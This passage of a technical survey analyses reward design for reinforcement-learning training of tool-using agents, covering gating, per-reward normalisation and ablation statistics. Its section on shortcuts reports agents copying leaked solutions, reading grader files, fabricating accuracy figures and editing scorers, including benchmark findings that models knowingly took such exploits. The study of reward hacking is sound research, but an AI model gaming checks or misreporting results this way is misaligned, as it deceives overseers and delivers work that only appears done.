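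Removing the process reward lowered average accuracy over four benchmarks from 34.95% to 28.97%. Five of those six points come from AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, where the number of right answers fell from seven to one. The other three scores fell by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The scores without the process reward are identical to those of a baseline that the paper describes as trained without the repaired rollouts, so the comparison may have removed both the process reward and the repaired rollouts. Gong and colleagues don't report results for the process reward without the gate, so their experiment doesn't test gating itself.

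### One author's account of a 4B search agent

In the self-published book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent with a reward that uses both a sum and a gate. The reward starts with the answer's F1 score, adds a bonus for grounding, which measures whether words in the answer appear in the retrieved passages, and subtracts penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

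With a plain weighted sum of rewards, exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the training reward kept rising. Verma attributes this to the agent searching a lot and producing grounded-looking answers to collect the extra rewards. But Verma also reports about one query per question at step 1,000, with grounding at about 88%. These figures fit better with an agent that had learned to search little and copy from what it found.

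Verma then multiplied the extras by a gate:

gate = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1)).

It is 0 for an F1 of 0, 0.31 for 0.5 and 0.73 for 1. Verma uses a smooth curve so that a nearly right answer earns part of the extras and the reward doesn't jump at a threshold. Verma also says the curve keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that, because it treats the reward as a fixed number.

Four ablations changed the structure of the training:

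| Version | What Verma reports |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed into repeated tool calls; stopped at about step 600 |
| Weighted sum without the gate | Kept training, but did worse and declined |
| Gate with a fixed weight | Worst of the four |
| Gate without Clip-Cov, which limits updates that would make the policy too predictable | Kept training, but accuracy swung up and down and multi-step questions suffered |

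The chapters on these runs give neither accuracy figures nor the number of random seeds for each version, and Verma later revised other results for the same agent. It is also unclear why the fixed-weight version ranks below a run that collapsed. Verma describes the fixed-weight version as a "constant gate, not adaptive", but if the gate has the same value for right and wrong answers, this version is just another weighted sum. The ablations are best read as one practitioner's experience, consistent with the findings of OPENREWARD and ParaAgent on ungated extra rewards.

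Studies disagree about what happens without extra reward terms. In OPENREWARD, Hu and colleagues found that a judge rewarded only for its verdict stopped searching, while Verma's agent searched far too much when rewarded only for its answer. Search-R1's answer-only reward also increased the number of searches in one run with a 3B model. An answer-only reward evidently doesn't push tool use in a fixed direction, so a designer needs to check whether a policy searches too little or too much before choosing an extra term to correct it.

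Verma suggests that using several rewards keeps training going because they rarely all stop providing a signal at once. With a gate, however, the additional rewards can distinguish only between answers that are at least partly right, so they help in this way only on questions the policy can already partly answer. Verma acknowledges this problem and, when nearly every answer scores zero, advises using supervised training, partial credit or a curriculum before gating.

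### Equal weights and changing weights

Qian and colleagues tested how much a correct tool call should count relative to correct format. They reduced ToolRL's maximum correctness reward from 3 to 1, the same as for format:

correctness reward = 2 × S / S_max − 1.

This change can reverse the ranking of two rollouts. In the earlier flight example, suppose one rollout makes the right booking but leaves out the required reasoning, while another has perfect format but books the wrong day. With the usual weights, the right booking earns 3.0 and the wrong one 2.8. With equal maximums, they earn 1.0 and 1.6. The wrong booking scores higher even though correctness still has twice the range of format, since its minimum is −1 and format's is 0.

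Qian and colleagues also studied reward scales that change during training, and concluded that these help models move smoothly from simple to complex behaviour. This is plausible, since a policy has to write readable calls before it can learn which calls are right. But the benefit depends on which part of the reward changes, since their rising target for reasoning length didn't help.

Training in separate stages is an extreme form of weight scheduling, in which a reward's weight switches between zero and its full value. This worked well in ToolsRL and DeSA, while ParetoPO's continuously adjusted weights improved little on fixed ones.

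GRPO magnifies small terms, so a schedule that cuts the format weight from 1 to 0.01 changes nothing in groups where answers differ only in their format reward. The schedule must set the weight to exactly zero to remove the format reward's influence in those groups.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalising them can also hide how much better one rollout is than another. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two rewards, one for a right answer and one for good tool use, each worth 1. If the first rollout gets only the answer reward and the second gets neither, the totals are 1 and 0, and GRPO gives advantages of 1 and −1. If the first gets both rewards and the second still gets neither, the totals are 2 and 0, but the advantages are still 1 and −1.

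NVIDIA researchers published Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) in January 2026. It normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. The rollout that wins on one reward still gets 1, but the one that wins on both now gets 2.

The disadvantage is that separate normalisation magnifies small differences in every group where a reward varies, even when some answers are right and others wrong. Suppose one of four rollouts has the right answer. That rollout and two of the wrong ones have a tool score of 0.8, and the third wrong one has 0.9. The tool reward has a weight of 0.5.

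| Rollout | Summed, then normalised | Normalised separately | Normalised separately, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, tool score 0.8 | 1.73 | 1.44 | 2.60 |
| Wrong answer, tool score 0.9 | −0.50 | 0.29 | −0.87 |
| Wrong answer, tool score 0.8 (two rollouts) | −0.62 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

When rewards are normalised separately, a lead of 0.1 on tool use is enough for the update to reinforce a wrong answer. A gate prevents this by setting the tool reward of every wrong rollout to 0. Yue and colleagues normalise the rewards separately, with a weight of 1 for the trajectory reward, which includes the answer, and 0.5 for the phase reward. This may help explain why ParaAgent did so badly without its gate.

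Yue and colleagues also compared separate normalisation with ordinary GRPO, which sums the rewards, using the same rewards for both. Separate normalisation raised success from 47.02% to 49.66% on ToolBench and from 14% to 24% on API-Bank, which is five more tasks out of 50. On ToolBench, ordinary GRPO called or found more of the reference tools, with a coverage score of 46.51% against 42.54%, but completed fewer tasks. Yue and colleagues conclude that summing favours tool coverage over finishing the task. The results suggest this, though the ToolBench gain is small and API-Bank is a small test.

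Verma had less success with a similar method called Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, also shortened to GDPO. Verma says it isn't NVIDIA's method, but the central step in both is to normalise each reward within the group before combining them. None of four versions beat the gated sum. The first normalised all five of the agent's rewards and failed, the second crashed or became unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

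Verma blames correlations between the rewards. Good searches improve both the answer and its grounding but also increase the cost penalty, so the signals partly cancel. A weighted sum has the same conflict, but separate normalisation can make the cost penalty much larger. Dilution is another likely cause, and Verma's notes on two of the runs mention it. If five rewards have equal weights and vary independently, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the combined advantage. ParaAgent has three rewards and gives the largest weight to the one that includes the answer, which may be why separate normalisation worked better there.

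## Shortcuts that models learn from tool-use rewards

Weights, gates and normalisation determine how much each reward counts, but they can't fix a reward that a policy can earn without doing the task. A shortcut is behaviour that earns a high reward but has little of the value the designer wanted, and that the policy would stop if the scorer checked what it currently misses.

Suppose an agent has to write a missing function that reads dates, and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass.

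| What the agent does | Reward | Value to the designer | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the function from an old build in another folder | 1 | Low | A shortcut |
| Writes a function with a bug that the tests miss | 1 | Low | An honest error |
| Writes a sound function by a method nobody expected | 1 | High | A capable solution |
| Rounds times to the day, as the instructions require, although users need the hour | 1 | Low | A badly chosen objective |

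If the designer deletes the old build, the first agent has to do something else. Adding a test for the bug won't change the code the second agent writes, but that code will now fail the test. In the last row, the scorer measures exactly what the instructions specify, so the fault is in the instructions.

Training makes accidental errors harder to distinguish from shortcuts. A bug first earns a reward by accident, but the update makes the bug more likely, and after many updates the policy may write it only because the tests miss it. The surest way to distinguish the two is to fix the scorer, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears.

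It can also be hard to tell a shortcut from a capable solution. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied models that reach correct answers to science questions without a valid derivation. They classify a method by its role in the solution, so trying candidate answers is legitimate if the search covers every case. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size (about 200,162), tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct. Whether the search counts as a shortcut depends on whether the task is meant to test number theory or just to find the factors.

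Shortcuts in tool use fall into three kinds, according to what the reward failed to check.

| Unchecked | Example | Direct test or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | The agent searches, then answers from memory | Alter the search results and see whether the answer changes |
| Source of the answer | The agent copies a solution left in its environment | Remove the solution |
| Integrity of the scorer | The agent edits the script that measures its speed | Run the scorer where the agent can't reach it |

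Possible shortcuts from earlier sections include writing long answers that contain the reference answer somewhere, using stock phrases that fool a judge, making 18 tool calls per question under a recall reward, making no calls when calls are penalised, and sending duplicate payment requests that a verifier accepts. Agents can also focus on the scorer itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that this happened with the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a July evaluation.

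### Searching without using the results

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) define tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use* as earning high rewards for format and correct answers even though the model's reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They expect it mainly with search tools, because an ordinary reward doesn't show whether the agent used what it found. When an agent runs code, by contrast, the output is often the answer and a failure is visible.

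They describe two symptoms. The first, which follows directly from the definition, is that changing the tool results doesn't change the reasoning or the answer. The second is that the agent keeps calling the same tool, which is weaker evidence because that tool may simply work best.

Their method, Proof-of-Use (PoU), gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool call, the policy must state whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it will use. Three rewards build on this:

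- The citation reward is 1 for a step in which the statement is readable, the cited passages exist, and the policy cites passages only if it called the results helpful. Otherwise it is −1. The scorer averages it over steps.
- The evidence reward tests one step per rollout. If the policy called the results helpful, the scorer replaces the cited passages with text on another topic and measures how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the policy called the results unhelpful, the scorer inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
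- The answer reward is α × support + (1 − α) × correctness. One judge score measures how well the cited passages support the answer, and the other compares the answer with the reference.

The weight α depends on c, a moving average of how often recent answers were right:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c))).

Here τ is a target accuracy and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. When c equals τ, support and correctness count equally. As accuracy rises above τ, correctness counts increasingly more than support. The total reward is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the basic format is wrong.

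The evidence reward measures whether the verdict "helpful" depends on the passages. It doesn't measure whether the answer depends on them, which is the dependence in the definition. A policy could therefore learn to recognise and cite relevant passages but still answer from memory. The table shows the reward such a policy would receive, assuming perfect citations and an evidence reward of 0.7 wherever the agent searched.

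| Rollout | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported by the cited passages | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right answer from memory, not supported by the cited passages | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Wrong answer, supported by the cited passages | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Right answer without a search | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The decorative search in the second row lowers the policy's reward by 0.17 early in training but by only 0.03 late in training, so the reward discourages tool-call hacking least when the policy is most accurate. The total also has no gate, and a wrong answer with good citations always outscores a right answer without a search. A language model writes the inserted passages to look relevant, whether or not they are true, so the reward may also train the policy to rely on plausible text.

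Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on GPT-5 rollouts and then with these rewards. They compared it with DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and answer rewards, and also retrained DeepResearcher with PoU's larger set of tools. The scores are averages over the paper's seven question-answering datasets.

| Agent | F1 | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, original tools | 53.9 | 61.8 |
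| DeepResearcher, PoU's tools | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| PoU, supervised stage only | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| PoU | 57.2 | 67.4 |

Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered PoU's score less than DeepResearcher's. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, PoU fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

These results show that PoU's agent is more accurate, but not that DeepResearcher had been ignoring its evidence or that PoU's rewards fixed this. PoU also started from GPT-5's rollouts, which may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point. In the retrained DeepResearcher, 94.6% of calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. Ma and colleagues treat this as tool-call hacking, but it could also reflect poor exploration of the new tools.

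The most direct evidence comes from a test that replaced the text of a tool result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while PoU marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The PoU paper describes this contrast as consistent, but gives only one reasoning step as an example and doesn't report how often it occurred. PoU's training had also rewarded this kind of judgment. A fuller test would corrupt the results in many rollouts and count how often the final answer stayed the same. Peng and colleagues ran a test closer to this for image tools, comparing real crops with random patches.

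### Copying solutions left in the environment

Shortcuts of the second kind are easier to see in logs, which record the files an agent read. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained 27B Qwen models on several kinds of computer work at once. In one of its environments, CodeWorld, the agent adds a feature to an existing program. The reward is 1 if all required tests of the new feature and the existing functions pass, and 0 otherwise.

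Some environments still contained the code that the agent was supposed to write. Agents found it in build folders, installation archives, caches and duplicate source folders, and copied it. In a similar environment for repairing bugs, one agent used a Git command to display the official fix. In one early run, agents copied code this way in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Rollouts with copying were therefore 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as those without.

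Copying has the greatest effect on hard tasks. When Zhang and colleagues screened their feature-writing tasks, 83% went unsolved in eight attempts. Their method compares each reward with the average of the others in the group, so if one rollout in a group of eight copies the solution and the other seven fail, the copy gets an advantage of 1 and each honest attempt gets −0.14. The policy then learns where to find the solution without learning how to write the feature.

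The copies existed in this task only because the designers created it by removing code from a finished program. An agent that relies on such copies will have nothing to copy when a user asks for a new feature. Looking for existing code is still often good engineering, and a user might be pleased if an agent found a working version in an old build.

To prevent copying, the researchers deleted the Git history that exposed fixes, along with the build files, installed copies and duplicate folders. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that an agent couldn't pass by editing the tests. The paper doesn't report how often agents copied after these changes. It also gives only one copying rate for the early run, so it shows that training rewarded copying but not how much training increased it.

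### Full reward for rollouts full of broken calls

Another of their environments, Claw-Anything, covers office tasks such as email and scheduling. Its score combines rule-based checks with a judge model, and any score of 0.70 or more earns the full reward of 1. The judge penalised invalid calls too little. At step 93 of training, one rollout earned the full reward even though the parser had rejected 90 of its tool calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 office rollouts used for training contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of turns. The reward then collapsed. Typically, the agent shortened a tag name and kept doing so after the error message had explained the correct form.

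Trajectory-level credit helps explain how this behavior spread, because a judge that ignores 90 broken calls in a successful rollout makes all 90 more likely. This is a borderline shortcut, since the broken calls didn't earn the reward and simply weren't penalized.

Zhang and colleagues also told the graders to credit only calls that had succeeded, and made three successive repairs:

| Restarted from step | Change | Result |
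|---|---|---|
| 70 | Subtract 0.1 per format error, with a minimum reward of 0 | Worsened again by step 146 |
| 130 | Halve the response budget and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 | Collapsed by step 187 |
| 170 | End the rollout with a reward of 0 at the first malformed call | Stable to step 270 |

Under the first penalty, ten errors reduce even a perfect score to 0, so further errors have no effect on the score. Ending the rollout at the first error solves this problem and leaves no later broken calls to reinforce. The final run lasted 100 steps, longer than either previous restart, but it kept the earlier repairs and may have needed them.

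Lenient grading may not be the only cause. In a later stage, the researchers updated the policy on one kind of task at a time. The reward on office tasks fell to zero by step 25, and tool calls again failed. A run that mixed the tasks in every update stayed stable.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

A training log covers one model in one environment, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares 13 models on the same tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. The prompt doesn't mention cheating. A program outside the agent's sandbox recomputes the correct result, and separate rules search the logs for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

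In one task, the agent must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3, in one run, found a metadata file meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. In another task, the agent must train and evaluate a classifier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

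Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 had mainly supervised training, while R1-Zero had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was higher in all four families of tasks.

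R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining, so neither can explain this gap. It must come from later training, which differed in two ways. R1-Zero had extensive reinforcement learning, and it lacked V3's supervised examples of how an assistant should behave. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit scorers, or supervised training may have taught V3 not to. Separating these explanations would require rates for the base model, for versions with each kind of training alone, and for a version with both. The comparison is even weaker evidence about tool-use rewards, because R1-Zero trained without tools. Thaman presents the comparison as observational and adds that reasoning-focused models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had higher rates than their siblings, but those models differ from their siblings in more ways.

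Thaman also hardened the tasks by restricting which files the agent could read, protecting the scorer, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). This fits the third condition in the definition, since most of the exploits stopped once the flaws were gone. The starting rate of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 rates in the main comparison, so the two figures must use different runs or weights. Thaman did not retrain any model, so hardening removed opportunities for exploits without changing what the models would do elsewhere.

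Harder versions of the tasks had the same exploits available, but solving them without exploits took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Every model's exploit rate was higher on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, an increase too small to be reliable on its own, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. A 0% exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use exploits on hard ones.

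### Naming a shortcut and taking it anyway

In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying that the exploit was more efficient. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely by planting shortcuts in data. Seven agents built prediction models and tried to improve their score on a public test set. A hidden test set without the planted shortcuts showed whether the improvement was real.

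In one of the three tasks, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer or device, and the value to predict is

learnable signal + entity's own offset + noise.

The public test set contains the same entities as the training data, so an agent can score well by averaging an entity's known values. This doesn't help on the hidden set, which contains new entities. The other tasks contain near-duplicate rows or random labels.

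Two judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with repeated entities, 72.5% with near-duplicates and 16.3% with random labels. Adding an instruction to avoid such patterns lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

Another judge looked for signs of awareness in runs that both judges had classified as hacking. It found them in at least 88% of runs for six of the seven agents, and in all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Kimi K2.5, the seventh, showed none in 47.1% of its 34 runs. Signs of awareness included both describing the pattern as a successful strategy and questioning its validity, but only questioning it suggests that an agent recognised a problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the pattern as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its runs and submitted the result anyway.

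The 57.1% figure also relies on a broader definition of hacking than the one used here. The judges were instructed to count "ordinary optimization" towards a flawed measure as hacking, even when the submitted code contained no direct exploit. In the basic prompt, the only stated goal was the best score, and averaging a customer's past values is sound practice if the same customers will return. Some of these runs are better described as the result of a badly chosen objective. The runs under the added instruction are harder to excuse, because that prompt explicitly warned against entity overlap and duplication.

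### Does rewarding only the outcome cause shortcuts?

Ma and colleagues attribute tool-call hacking to outcome rewards. They argue that training reinforces a tool that earns reward early, and that the policy neglects the others because no reward corrects individual steps. This is plausible, but none of their ablations varies the reward and measures how often the policy ignores its evidence.

An outcome reward leaves room for shortcuts because it scores a copied solution the same as an honest one. Whether training favours copying depends on how often each succeeds. Suppose a policy copies in 5% of rollouts and succeeds in 90% of those, while its honest attempts succeed 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.14, so copying scores 0.76 above average and honest attempts score 0.04 below. If honest attempts also succeeded 90% of the time, the reward would favour neither.

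This would explain why shortcuts are more common on hard tasks, as they were in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in science questions, where the share of solutions with a shortcut rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Their automatic detector found only 61% of the shortcuts experts had confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher. But these figures describe finished models whose training mixed many methods, so they can't show that outcome rewards were the cause.

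Other evidence suggests that an outcome reward is neither sufficient nor necessary for shortcuts to appear. In CodeWorld, the model could copy solutions only because they were available, and the researchers removed them without changing the reward. Search agents can learn to use the evidence they retrieve without a separate reward for doing so. Jin and colleagues' agent did far better with a good search engine than with random passages, which wouldn't happen if it ignored the search results. Some of the clearest shortcuts appeared under intermediate rewards, such as the recall reward for chemistry calls and OPENREWARD's ungated tool reward.

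A direct test would put the same leak in every environment, train copies of one model with different rewards, and count how often each copy uses the leak. It would also need a version of the tasks without the leak, to distinguish policies that learned to do the tasks from those that learned only where to find the answers.

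## How far reward ablations can be trusted

An ablation of a reward term compares the scores of a model trained with the term and a model trained without it. Three conditions must hold for the result to support the claim that the term helps. The difference in scores has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe, the score has to measure something other than the reward, and both variants need the same amount of tuning. Most ablations of tool-use rewards train each variant only once, so they can't establish the first condition. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* notes that papers on tool calling typically report a single run, with ToolRL and Tool-N1 among its examples.

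### Sampling error on a small test

Papers on search agents often report scores on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) / n). At 40% accuracy on Bamboogle, this is 4.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such systems is 6.2 points. A 3-point gap is about four questions, and two equally good systems could differ by 10 points by chance.

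That calculation treats the two tests as independent. Both systems normally answer the same questions, which removes some of the noise because only questions that exactly one system gets right affect the gap. If one system alone is right on 14 questions and the other alone on 10, the standard error of the gap falls to 3.9 points, but two equally good systems would still produce a split at least this uneven 54% of the time.

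Verma chose between checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking. The 95% margin of error is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500. Both scores probably fell because the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores tends to have been lucky on those particular questions. A researcher who tries many rewards and reports the best one's score on the same test introduces the same upward bias.

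The larger test confirmed which version of the training recipe was best. However, a second evaluation with 500 questions per dataset gave that version an average of 23.1%, compared with 30.8% in the first. Sampling error is too small to explain this difference, so the evaluation procedures probably differed. Verma does not resolve the conflict.

### Variation between training runs

Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe sample different rollouts, and each update changes the rollouts that follow, so the runs can end with different policies. Jin and colleagues got a large gain on Bamboogle from adding a format reward when training a 3B base model. Test-set sampling error can't explain that gain, but they trained each variant only once.

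*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation while comparing sets of supervised examples. The study gave a 7B vision-language model tools for zooming and running code, trained it on example rollouts, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. One version learned from 2,000 examples, most with at least four tool calls. The other learned from 320 of these, chosen mainly for long reasoning before each call. In the main pair of runs, the version trained on the smaller set scored 3.5 points higher over 6,431 questions. Across three training seeds, it scored higher every time, but the average difference was 2.1 points.

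The standard deviation between seeds was 1.08 points with the full set and 0.19 with the smaller one. Three runs give too rough an estimate of spread to establish that the smaller set makes training more stable. If the true spreads were equal, a ratio this large would occur about 6% of the time. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the total. On CharXiv, which has 1,000 questions about charts, the standard deviation with the full set was 3.36 points.

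Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared eight sources of reinforcement learning tasks for an 8B agent that works in a terminal, keeping the reward and all other training settings the same. Average scores on three benchmarks ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, a spread of 7.6 points, while repeated runs differed by 2.0 points. They conclude that the source matters, and the best source's lead is convincing. But the other seven scores fall within 3.3 points of each other. Seven runs of a single recipe would spread about that far if their standard deviation were 1.2 points, so the order of those seven means little.

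Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs per variant needed to detect a true difference Δ:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. This many runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Verma's own σ is about 5 points, which means 16 runs per variant for a 5-point effect and 98 for a 2-point effect. With the larger figure from Hu and colleagues, 1.08 points, a 2-point effect needs about five runs, or six after allowing for the fact that σ itself comes from a small sample. The required number differs by a factor of about 20 between the two setups, so a researcher needs to measure σ in the setup that the ablation will use.

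### The same model under different test settings

Scores can also change without any training. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency* tested five models on BFCL with ten random seeds each. Single-turn scores were stable, but multi-turn scores deviated by up to about 3 points, because a small early difference can change every later call in a conversation.

Other settings had larger effects on the multi-turn scores. Passing the conversation history in the model's own chat format, instead of pasting it all into one user message as Qian and colleagues did for ToolRL, raised scores by 6 to 8 points. Keeping earlier reasoning in the transcript added 2 to 5 points for models that reason before they answer. A few extra instructions in the system prompt improved Qwen3-4B by at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does.

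If two reward variants use the same settings, most of these effects cancel. They don't cancel in comparisons between papers, and may not cancel between a trained model and its untrained starting point. For example, if the chat format is unfamiliar to the starting model, training can teach the model to handle it, and the gain looks like better tool use.

Error bars can also leave out the variation between training runs. In another experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B on either 700 single-turn or 700 multi-turn examples. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the untrained model scored 22.7 ± 0.9, the model trained on single-turn examples scored 20.2 ± 0.6, and the model trained on multi-turn examples scored 15.9 ± 0.4. They trained each model only once, so the error bars reflect only repeated tests of the same model. A second training run could produce a score well outside them.

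### Terms that depend on each other

Most ablations start from the full reward and remove one term at a time. Suppose two terms both teach the policy to write valid calls, and accuracy is 50% with either term or both, but 40% with neither. Removing one term leaves accuracy at 50%, so neither appears to matter, although removing both would lower accuracy by 10 points. An ablation can also overstate a term's effect when the term works only in combination with another. In ParaAgent, the reward for following a plan improved results on ToolBench with its gate and worsened them without it, so a single number can't describe its effect.

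A factorial design avoids the problem by training a separate model for each combination of reward terms. Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) did this in *DAGent* for two reward terms in a research agent that divides a question into subtasks and runs each one separately. One term halves the reward for subtasks whose results never feed into the final answer, and the other penalises invalid plans. The table shows an 8B model's average accuracy, in percent, across three benchmarks.

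| | With plan penalty | Without plan penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half reward for unused subtasks | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| Full reward for every subtask | 54.3 | 53.3 |

Halving the reward for unused subtasks adds 1.9 points with the plan penalty and 1.8 without it. The plan penalty adds 1.1 points with the halving and 1.0 without it. There is no sign that the two terms interact, so removing them one at a time would have given the same answer in this case.

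The experiment gives good evidence that the two terms help together, but weaker evidence about each one. The scores with both terms and with neither are averages over three training seeds, and they differ by about 3 points, which is more than three standard errors even if the three benchmarks rise and fall together. The scores with only one term come from single runs. The difference between a single run and a three-run average has a standard error of about 0.8 points if the benchmarks vary independently, and more if they don't, so the plan penalty's 1.1 points could easily be due to chance.

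Stages of training also interact. In experiments by Raoof and colleagues, a set of short programming problems was the best of eight sources for reinforcement learning but ranked 85th of 95 as a source of supervised examples. SWE-smith, a set of bug-fixing tasks, ranked first for supervised training and sixth for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs started from a model already trained on SWE-smith rollouts, which may have left the model less to learn from those tasks. Similarly, a reward term can lose its value if supervised examples have already taught the behavior it rewards.

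### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually tune the weights of their full reward and then remove a term without retuning the rest. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they compared the best of four format weights with a single answer-only setting. If four equally good variants differ only by chance, the best score is on average about one standard deviation above their true level. With a standard deviation of 1.08 points, choosing the best of four therefore adds 1.1 points without any real improvement, as much as the plan penalty seemed to add in *DAGent*.

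Liu and colleagues tested five levels of reward for unused subtasks when the plan penalty was applied, and half reward was best on all three benchmarks. They tested only two levels without the penalty, so a different level might have been best in that case.

Removing a term also raises each remaining term's share of the total reward. If a reward has three equally weighted terms, one for the answer and two for tool use, removing one tool term raises the answer's share from a third to a half. A gain could then come from the greater emphasis on answers, even if the removed term was harmless.

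A fair comparison gives both variants the same number of tuning attempts and chooses their settings on questions that aren't in the final test. The chosen settings then need training runs with new seeds, because the best tuning run may have scored well by chance.

### Scoring with the training reward

A policy trained with a reward for citations should cite more. An increase in citations shows that training worked, but not that the answers improved. Total training reward is no better a measure, since Verma's search agent lost accuracy while its reward showed no sign of a problem. Verma also found that training reward lagged behind changes in the model's ability by 50 to 100 steps, so comparing reward curves can mislead even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward.

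The problem is less obvious when only one variant trains on the test measure. Song and colleagues compared three answer rewards using cover match, which was one of the three. The F1 variant still came first, but the test could have understated its lead over the variant trained on cover match. Using related judge models in training and testing creates the same problem.

### Gains from rewards without information

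Some models improve even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics without tools. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, and rewarding answers that matched an incorrect reference raised it by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Spurious rewards like these often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The researchers suggest that training amplified habits the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% after.

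Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced consistent gains. The two explanations are compatible, since training with uninformative rewards could bring out memorised answers as well as habits of reasoning.

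A study that compared only the trained and untrained models would have attributed all 29.1 points to the correctness reward. Comparing two trained variants is safer because both include any gain that training produces regardless of the reward. Many tool-use experiments start from Qwen models, so gains over an untrained Qwen model need particularly careful interpretation, though these results don't show how large that reward-independent gain is when the model calls tools.

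A placebo reward can directly measure how much of a reward term's effect depends on its connection to behaviour. The trainer computes the term as usual but shuffles its values among the rollouts, which keeps their size and spread but removes that connection. Huang and colleagues used this kind of control when they shuffled credit among searches, and accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues used a comparable control for training data. Examples selected for long reasoning before each call led to 69.75% accuracy, compared with 66.67% for a random selection. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths reached 68.39%, so the mix accounted for more than half of the apparent gain.

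### "Every component contributes on at least one benchmark"

Papers often defend a reward with several terms by showing that removing any one of them lowers at least one benchmark score. This is weak evidence, because a useless term has an even chance of appearing to help on each benchmark. The table gives the probability of this result when none of the terms has an effect and the benchmarks vary independently.

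| Benchmarks | Removing one useless term lowers at least one score | Removing each of four useless terms does so |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |
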